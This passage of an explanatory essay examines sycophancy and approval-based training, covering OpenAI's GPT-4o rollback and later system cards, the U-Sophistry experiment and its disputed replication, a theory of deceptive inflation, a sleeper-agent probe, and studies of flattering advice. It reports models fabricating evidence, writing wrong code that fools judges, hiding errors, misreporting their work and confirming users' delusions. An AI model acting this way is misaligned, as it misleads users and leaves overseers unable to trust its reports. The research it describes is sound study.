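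The first of these promises is the most important, because in April the company already had the relevant warning and lacked only a reason to act on it. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify. If the company blocks a launch for sycophancy, the public may never learn of it, and if a launch goes ahead, outsiders may not know whether testers had no worries or managers overruled them again.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that better training would remove the cause. He told Goldman that a company might try to teach a model not to be sycophantic and instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Training would not penalize flattery that nobody noticed, as with the undetected fraud in Christiano's 2021 story. A model trained this way would stop praising the soggy cereal cafe but might still gently overpraise a plausible plan.

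### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI did build the missing test and reported the results in the sycophancy section of GPT-5's system card, the safety report published with the model. During training, the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5's responses were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

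This is a large improvement, and the measurement on real traffic is the sort of evidence the company lacked in April. The card gives no score for HH, so it is unclear how much of the problem the rollback had solved. Adler's worry also applies here. If a similar scoring method supplied both the training reward and the test result, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the method recognises. Experts could rule this out by independently judging the substance of the advice.

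Two later system cards for ChatGPT's default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), list no sycophancy evaluation in their contents. Both instead report tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. But emotional reliance is a different problem, and a test for it would not penalize a model for telling an engineer that a flawed design is excellent.

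The August card also describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1% of messages from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with policy, significantly fewer than its predecessor's 96.7%. Online experiments showed no increase in bad responses, and the company released the model while promising to keep monitoring. This case is weaker than the first because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and the online experiments measured harmful responses directly, whereas those of 2025 had measured whether people were pleased. In both cases, though, the company released a model after reassuring results from live users, despite a warning from another kind of test.

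OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a way to test a new model without asking users whether they are pleased. The model writes a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, and an automatic system labels the results. OpenAI uses this to forecast how often a model will produce content that its rules forbid. The same method could count flattering replies before release, if the labelling system could recognise flattery in subjects where users can't.

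OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and required it to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links this requirement to security risks. It also reports a test for models that misrepresent their own coding work, for example by claiming to have run checks that they never ran. On tasks chosen to provoke this behavior, the previous model misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

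### GPT-4o's users and the pressure to grow

Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of them felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, still found people trying to recreate the old model.

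Users can reasonably prefer warmth, and a kind answer can also be correct. But users who miss GPT-4o's tone send OpenAI the same feedback as users who miss its uncritical agreement, which makes it hard for the company to tell them apart.

Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees and said OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said the new, safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson told them that OpenAI watches return rates because people come back to a product they find useful.

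That defence is reasonable for most uses, and a growth target does not prove that anyone traded accuracy for growth. Lambert, who had talked to people doing this training at several laboratories, wrote in May 2025 that they were not thinking about user retention at all. His report and the Times account are compatible. The people who train a model can ignore retention while the people who choose between finished models look at it closely, so that the choice still favours models that bring users back.

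In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red", delaying other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2025). Excerpts from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, link his memo to how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on data distilled from their choices. People involved in the training said this was called "local user preference optimization" internally. GPT-4o's success led engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

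According to the same article, prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. If so, users' approval rose while the abilities OpenAI could check against known answers barely improved. Some of that approval may have been deserved, since a science test would not measure clearer explanations or a better understanding of what users are asking for.

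## An experiment in which training on approval misled human judges, and the dispute over it

OpenAI could count how many people liked its April 2025 update but not how often the model was wrong, because the questions users bring to ChatGPT have no answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers. They trained small language models on a stand-in for human approval, then paid people to judge the models' answers under a time limit and checked those judgments against the known answers. After training, the judges approved more answers overall, but the share of correct answers hardly changed, and the judges accepted far more of the wrong answers than before.

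Wen and colleagues, who published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, named the effect *U-Sophistry*. A model becomes better at convincing people that it is right, which is unintended by its developers (hence the "U"). In December 2025, three researchers who had tried to build on the experiment argued that faults in its training set-up had produced much of the effect. Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strong it is in ordinary training.

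### Two tasks with an answer key

For reading comprehension, the team used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Panels of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answers. Of the four options for each question, the team kept the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one of the two and write an argument for it.

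The programming part of the experiment used APPS, a collection of difficult puzzles. Each puzzle came with tests, 34 on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. The team used Meta's Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the puzzles. They first trained each model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a score that stood in for human approval. For the reading questions, they tried scores from two reward models. The task-specific one imitated the verdicts people had given on similar answers and arguments in an earlier study. The team trained the general one on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two models and pick the better one.

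No large enough set of human verdicts existed for the puzzles, so the team based the training score on how people checked programs in a pilot. People wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the score gave a program one point if it passed the two easiest tests and zero otherwise. This crude score correlated better with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). The judges' verdicts correlated with each other at only 0.63.

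### What happened to the judges

Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The team had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped those who cheated, were careless or agreed with whatever the model wrote. Judges had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 minutes for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for accurate judgments. They did not know which version of the model they were judging.

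Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 15 minutes for an average passage. In 3 minutes, judges could do little more than search for the relevant part, which made the answers hard to check.

| | Reading, task-specific score | Reading, general score | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
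| Judges' false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training on the task-specific score, the judges in the reading setting got more than half of their verdicts wrong, which is worse than chance.

The team calculated the false positive rates using only questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly, about 100 per setting, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise. The judges also grew more confident in their mistakes. On the reading questions, more of them said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. On the programs, their confidence shifted mostly towards 75%, perhaps because programmers know it is hard to be certain that a program has no bugs.

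The error rate rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific score, 76% with the general one and 90% on the programs, so a few gullible judges hired by chance would not explain the overall increase. The evidence from the programs is weaker, because there were only ten programming judges and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the reading settings). The judges spent at least as much time on the trained model's work. The reading judges used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540.

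As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness itself and had people judge the output on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imitation scores. On the reading questions, the arguments became less persuasive because the score did not reward persuasion, and many judges marked themselves unsure. On the programs, the judges' confidence matched actual correctness more closely than before. The convincing errors therefore came from the choice of score, not from reinforcement learning itself.

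### Why the wrong answers were convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, it quoted irrelevant passages or switched from defending answer A to defending answer B partway through. After training, it stuck to its answer and made up more convincing evidence. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which readers can use for free. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, and supported it with invented quotations full of statistics about the British, American and Australian economies. The judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct, but figures on national income would not have answered a question about publishers even if they had been real.

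On the programming puzzles, the trained model got better at passing the kind of test a person writes in ten minutes. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the judge's own tests.

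The trained model also avoided the mistakes that programmers look for. In one puzzle, a cinema clerk who starts without any change sells 25-ruble tickets to a queue of customers, each holding a note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The starting model's program looked up the customers one and two places back without checking that they existed, a classic fault that a judge quickly spotted. The trained model's program did not have this fault. It passed all five tests the judge wrote, and the judge accepted it, though it was wrong.

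The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled logic. Judges who could not follow the code relied on writing tests instead, and the model had improved most at passing those tests.

Developers usually discover reward hacking by looking at a few examples. For example, when an earlier team trained a summarising model on word overlap with reference summaries, anyone could see that its text was barely readable. Spot checks work less well against U-Sophistry because the person checking has the same weaknesses as the judges. Wen and colleagues warn that this applies to them and their readers too.

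### A detector for planted deception

Much of the earlier research on misleading AI studied deception that researchers had planted. A well-known example is the *sleeper agent*, a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. A team at Anthropic had found that a simple probe could expose such a model. They recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on two short exchanges, one in which an AI affirms that it is helpful and one in which it denies it, and used the difference between the recordings to detect flawed outputs. Given one flawed program and one sound program from the sleeper agent, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time.

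Wen and colleagues strengthened this probe with a small neural network, searched for the best settings, and tried it on their own trained model. It did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A sleeper agent may process prompts containing the trigger differently, leaving a distinct internal state that a probe can detect, whereas a model that has drifted towards convincing errors may produce right and wrong answers in the same way. The result covers one kind of probe on one small model, so other detectors might do better. But a detector's success on planted deception is poor evidence that it will work on deception that was not planted.

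### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which also appears on the ICLR 2026 website. They had planned to extend the work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. At first they reproduced the original pattern, in which the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

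With two options, a model that always gives the same letter is right about half the time whatever the question, so training can improve only the argument. The critics traced the habit to the code, which cut every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked it whether the shortened one still settled the question. It judged the remaining text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. (With the full story, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly, so it was a reasonable judge.)

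The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's response, but not the story. Suppose a question asks why a captain turns his ship around near the end of a story. The model was given only the opening, so it invents a motive. The reward model cannot check that motive against the story, so its score reflects how well the response argues for its answer. In the formula for the ideal trained model, a right answer and a wrong one with equally good arguments then have the same score r, and only the quality of the argument affects which becomes more frequent.

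The critics complain that the paper does not mention these choices. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive a fragment of it, so readers could hardly have guessed from the table what had happened.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering instead of afterwards. Training on a stand-in for approval now raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

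In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the pattern they had set out to explain, a rising score with falling accuracy, did not return. So the missing stories cannot be the whole cause of that pattern, although the critics say elsewhere in their post that they are. The change of model or of prompts must have played a part. The critics did not test the two separately, because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and they had an academic budget. They argue that either explanation makes the original finding fragile. That seems right, because an effect that disappears with a slightly newer model or a slightly different prompt is a poor guide to what other training will do.

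The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. It cut off puzzle descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% to 35% of them, and limited the programs to the same length. A model may learn to write dense programs to fit the limit, which would explain some of the unreadable code without any pressure to confuse judges. But the critics did not rerun this experiment, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect there.

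### The authors' reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the same post. They wrote that they had neither told the models to deceive nor directly rewarded deception, and that the flawed reward model was part of the design. They argued that a reward model that cannot see the text imitates real people, who don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They added that earlier experiments on overseeing AI had also given judges less information than the AI. They defended the shortened stories on the grounds that common training software truncates its inputs and that many companies, unlike the richest laboratories, cannot afford to train on long texts.

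The argument about real judges has some force, but it is weaker than it first appears. In the earlier experiments, judges without the text had other help, such as a second AI arguing the opposite side or a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward models here had no such help, and they were given less of the passage than the busy people they were meant to imitate, who had all of it. Cutting the story for the model in training is harder to defend, because it makes the task impossible for the system being judged rather than simulating a weak judge. No company that wanted right answers would do this knowingly.

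So the reading experiment shows that skill at getting high scores from a reward model can carry over to persuading people who have more information than the reward model, but it does not show what ordinary training does. The carry-over was not certain in advance, because many tricks that earn high scores from a reward model look absurd to people. The programming experiment holds up better against the critics' objections. Its training score resembled the way its judges checked programs, and the critics themselves describe their objections to it as minor. But its result is based on ten students, with a p-value of 0.049.

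Chandna and colleagues ran no human study in their repaired experiment, so they measured correctness but not the false positive rate. Their trained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how convincing those errors were. Suppose the false positive rate had risen as it did in the original study with the general score, from 46.7% to 70.2%, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Judges would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 before training and 20 after it. Users would have received slightly fewer undetected errors, although judges would have caught a much smaller share of the errors the model made. That would be good for most users but still a problem for anyone who relied on reviewers to catch the remaining errors.

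The critics' new prompts also describe an aid that people rating a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website don't have, a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Those people have to look up quotations themselves, and invented quotations were among the most effective tricks in the original experiment.

The two results may differ because of which was easier to improve, the answers or the arguments for them. When the stories were cut, the model could not improve its answers, so training improved only its arguments. When it had the full stories, finding the right answer was the easier way to raise its score. If this explanation is right, training on approval should do the most harm on tasks that the system cannot yet do well and that the judges cannot check. A laboratory might then see U-Sophistry on tasks at the limit of a model's abilities and little of it elsewhere.

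### Raters who see only part of the work

The theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, whose examples of hidden error messages and overlong logs came up earlier, gives this dispute a more exact form. It compares the true value of what an AI system does with the value that it appears to have to a rater who sees only part of it. If an outcome looks better than it is, the gap is an overestimation error, and if it looks worse, an underestimation error. Write J for the average true value that a way of behaving produces, J_obs for the average apparent value, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

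J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Training on the rater's feedback maximises J_obs. The paper names two ways in which this can go wrong, both defined by comparison with some reference behaviour, such as the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺ goes up and so does J_obs. The system looks better because the rater overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: E⁻ goes down and so does J. The rater underestimates the system less, but the system has paid for this with worse work.

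The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead spends all of it on the report, which informs the adviser better but hurts the project.

The main theorem covers cases in which no behaviour is both truly best and best-looking. If the same events also always look the same to the rater, the behaviour that training favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof follows almost directly from the equation above. The best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left side is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

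An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An assistant has to install a program, and the installation works half the time. A working program is worth 6 to the user, an untouched computer 0, a failure with an error message −3, and a failure with the message hidden −4, because the user cannot diagnose it. The rater sees only the log. If the log is empty, the assistant either did nothing or hid a failure, and this rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25%. The rater therefore values an empty log at −1 on average.

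| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the human judges, so training favours hiding. A hidden failure looks 3 points better than it is and happens half the time, so the average overestimation (E⁺) rises from 0 to 1.5, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

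The outcome depends on how likely the rater thinks a hidden failure is. Above 75%, showing errors would look best again. At exactly 75% the two behaviours tie, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves for a general class of such problems that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can abruptly switch the best behaviour when there is a tie. In real training, the penalty weighted by β makes the switch steep but continuous. Even so, two companies whose raters differ slightly in how much they trust a clean log could end up with assistants that behave very differently.

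A rater's suspicion can also leave the user worse off. Suppose another installation always works and by default leaves nothing in the log. A success with an empty log is worth 6, and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 5. A rater who thinks an empty log means success only half the time values it at 3, so training favours the long log. The user loses 1 so that the rater can feel sure, which is called overjustification. A rater who thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time values it at 5.4, more than the long log. But an assistant that skips the installation also leaves an empty log, so training doesn't favour doing the work over doing nothing. In the paper's simulations, trusting raters did lead the system to skip the installation.

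The paper acknowledges that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If the assistant always hid its failures, for example, such a rater would treat an empty log as a sign of failure. But raters can learn how the system behaves only if somebody eventually finds the hidden failures.

When developers interpret ratings, they could also allow for what the raters cannot see. The paper tested this on four small simulated cases in which ordinary training went wrong, using an artificial rater whose beliefs were known exactly. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three of the four, though the paper says one of these was luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain the necessary information. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, developers cannot learn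 from any number of ratings how much the rater minds the hiding. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs this precisely, so the method is not ready for practical use.

### The experiment in terms of the theory

To estimate the two errors for the judges in the experiment, we can treat a correct output as worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An output appears to be worth 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. E⁺ is then the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted, and E⁻ the share that are right but rejected. In the notation of the earlier approval formula, these are (1 − c)·f and c·(1 − t). Approval minus correctness equals E⁺ − E⁻, and the judges' error rate equals E⁺ + E⁻. Assuming correctness stayed exactly flat, we can therefore calculate the change in each error from the published figures.

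On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong programs. Judges accepted about 14 more of them per 100 outputs and rejected the same number of right programs as before. On the reading questions, training with the general score led judges to accept about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and reject 1 fewer right answer. Training with the task-specific score led them to accept about 11 more wrong answers and reject 5 more right ones. If correctness moved by 2 points, each estimate would shift by 1. E⁺ and approval both rose in all three settings, which is deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

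In the theory, raters lack access to some of the information. The judges in the reading task had the whole passage but only three minutes to search its 3,700 words, which left them in much the same position because they saw only the parts their search turned up.

On this view, the two sides tested opposite ends of a scale. Wen and colleagues used a reward model that was given none of the story, and the critics used one that was given all of it. When the rater sees everything and judges it competently, the apparent value is the true value, so the theory also predicts the critics' result. Most hard-to-check work lies somewhere between. For example, a manager who approves a market analysis reads the summary and perhaps two of its thirty sources. The reading experiments do not show how much deceptive inflation training produces in such cases, so that still has to be measured.

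### Measuring the effect in stronger models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study of other tasks and judges, measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds also became more frequent in the paper's marketplace test. As in the earlier experiment, ratings rose while content got worse, but a count of weasel words does not measure how many people a response misled.

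*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system supplies the feedback instead of a person. One of its prompts instructs a model called Bob to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion about another model's solution, by fabrication if necessary. Wen and colleagues had set out to avoid instructing models to deceive. Such instructions can help researchers build a judge that withstands attack, but they don't let researchers measure how far a model drifts towards misleading people when nobody has asked it to.

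To decide between the two sides, researchers would train a current model with full information on a stand-in for approval. They would then show its wrong answers, and the starting model's wrong answers to the same questions, to people with three minutes each. The original study took only 150 hours of human judging. Finding enough wrong answers would be harder. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already got between 92% and 95% of the QuALITY questions right in the critics' check. At that rate, collecting 100 wrong answers would take between 1,250 and 2,000 questions, and more if both versions had to fail on the same ones. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but researchers would first have to establish the right answers, which gets more difficult as models improve.

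## Advice that people rate highly and that serves them badly

Wen and colleagues used reading questions and puzzles that came with answers. When someone asks an AI system whether to leave a job, confront a friend or open a second shop, the situation will happen only once, and nobody has a correct answer to check the advice against.

Suppose a woman called Nadia quarrels with her sister over money and asks an AI system whether to apologise. It replies that she did nothing wrong and can wait for her sister to call, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. A year later the two still hardly speak. If the advice was bad, this evidence comes too late to affect her rating. It is also weak evidence, because Nadia cannot know what would have happened if she had apologised, and her sister might have stayed angry anyway. Nadia has probably gone back to the system since then, and it may have influenced how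 she interprets the result of its own advice by telling her that the long silence proves how unreasonable her sister is.

Researchers could test whether apologising works better than waiting by studying many people who, like Nadia, have quarrelled with a sister. Suppose apologising mends 60% of such quarrels and waiting mends 40%. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16σ²/d² people in each of its two groups, where d is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Here d is 0.2 and σ is about 0.5, so the trial needs about 100 people who apologise and 100 who wait. Nadia can observe only her own quarrel. The company behind the system has millions of users, but it records their ratings and not whether their quarrels were mended.

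### Strangers' verdicts as a check on personal advice

An easy way to check advice about a quarrel is to compare it with the opinions of people who have no stake in it. On Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole forum, people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, 3,027 general requests for advice, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. An AI judge, which the team had checked against human raters, identified replies that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

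The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and affirmed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be the average of the results on the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). If so, it must mean percentage points, because the forum's own rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On the general requests, people affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time, so the models' average would be about 87%. A reader who took the 49% as a relative increase would calculate 58% instead.

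The percentages also leave out replies that took no explicit side. For the typical model, they count only 885 replies to the general requests and only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies on harmful acts. A typical model explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful acts. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as quiet approval, so users may have felt endorsed more often than that. Companies have since replaced this generation of models, which includes GPT-4o.

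The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the wrongdoer in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, from warm to machine-like, and the other varied whether participants were told the reply came from a person or an AI system. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in eight rounds of live chat with a model that either supported or disapproved of what they had done. The supportive model affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems did.

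This table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
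| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that ran the live chat as an A/B test would see only the results in the last four rows and would release the supportive model. OpenAI had figures like those for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but none like the figures in the first two rows.

The messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute were consistent with their ratings. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% after a supportive one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which probably explains part of the difference.

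Some obvious safeguards did not help. Tone made no significant difference to people's judgement, so a company can't solve the problem by making its assistant sound less friendly. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI system rated its quality lower and trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. People who saw the adviser as objective were more affected by its support. Many described the supportive model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

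### What the experiments measured and what a letter to *Science* disputed

The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and had the smallest effects on judgement. It also provided the weakest evidence of who was right, because no forum had voted on the participants' real quarrels. The researchers had asked for conflicts similar to four examples, so many participants were probably partly to blame. But some were surely in the right, and the disapproving model may have pushed them towards an apology they did not owe. Being unwilling to repair a relationship is also sometimes wise, for instance after abuse.

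None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so the gap between the groups could come from the supportive model making people surer of themselves, from the disapproving one making them doubt themselves, or from both. The experiments also measured intentions, which people reported right after the conversation, and nobody checked later whether they had made up with anyone.

In July 2026, *Science* printed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the paper it had published in March. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but objected to the human baseline. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange at length, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not capture how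 people talk to each other in real life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic. Meng added that a less agreeable system might also seem less empathetic, and so less appealing to use.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. The team had chosen strangers with no stake as the baseline because many users regard AI systems as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers in place of the forum. They call it an open question whether friends and relatives would agree more or less often than strangers.

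Meng's objection weakens the comparison between AI and people. If Nadia's friends would also have told her to wait for her sister's call, the system was no worse than her usual advisers, although a friend may know the sister and has to live with the consequences. The objection does not apply to the experiments, which compared two versions of an AI adviser. People preferred the version that made them less willing to apologise.

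### What users did with Claude's advice

Experiments can't show how often such advice occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2024 study of sycophancy in preference data.

They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their own values. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

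| Category | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgement over to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

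Most of the conversations were not about personal advice. About 40% were about software, and less than 1% of those were moderate or severe cases. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health.

In conversations classed as reality distortion, Claude most often agreed with what users already suspected and rarely invented things outright. Users suggested that relatives or officials were spying on them, Claude confirmed it, and the users built further suspicions on that confirmation. In disputes between partners, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In conversations classed as action distortion, it wrote complete messages to partners and family members, which users seem to have sent unchanged. Sharma and colleagues stress that users asked for all of this, with questions such as "am I wrong" and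 "what should I do", and seldom pushed back.

### Thumbs-up before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent within each subject area, which counts against the explanation that people give warmer ratings to conversations about their personal lives.

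The team then picked out conversations in which the user seemed to have acted on what Claude said or taken it to heart. Where this involved actions or value judgements, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below the average. Users who had sent messages Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Where it involved false beliefs, the share stayed above the average. These users had ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs that had led them to do so.

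The method cannot show that people find out about bad advice once they act on it, because the classifier recognised harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give low ratings. Someone who sent a damaging message and never returned to the conversation, or never connected the damage with the message, would not appear in that group. The ratings that stayed high are more informative. A user who has adopted a false belief, like a judge who has accepted a wrong answer, has no reason to complain.

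High ratings could do harm if developers train on them, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's equivalent of the reward models described earlier. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, sampled up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers as users did, choosing from more replies should have raised the share of such answers, but the share barely changed. The preference model was trained on people's judgements of honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which seems to have removed the bias in the raw ratings. But it did not penalise disempowering answers either, and the AI grader that identified them was inconsistent.

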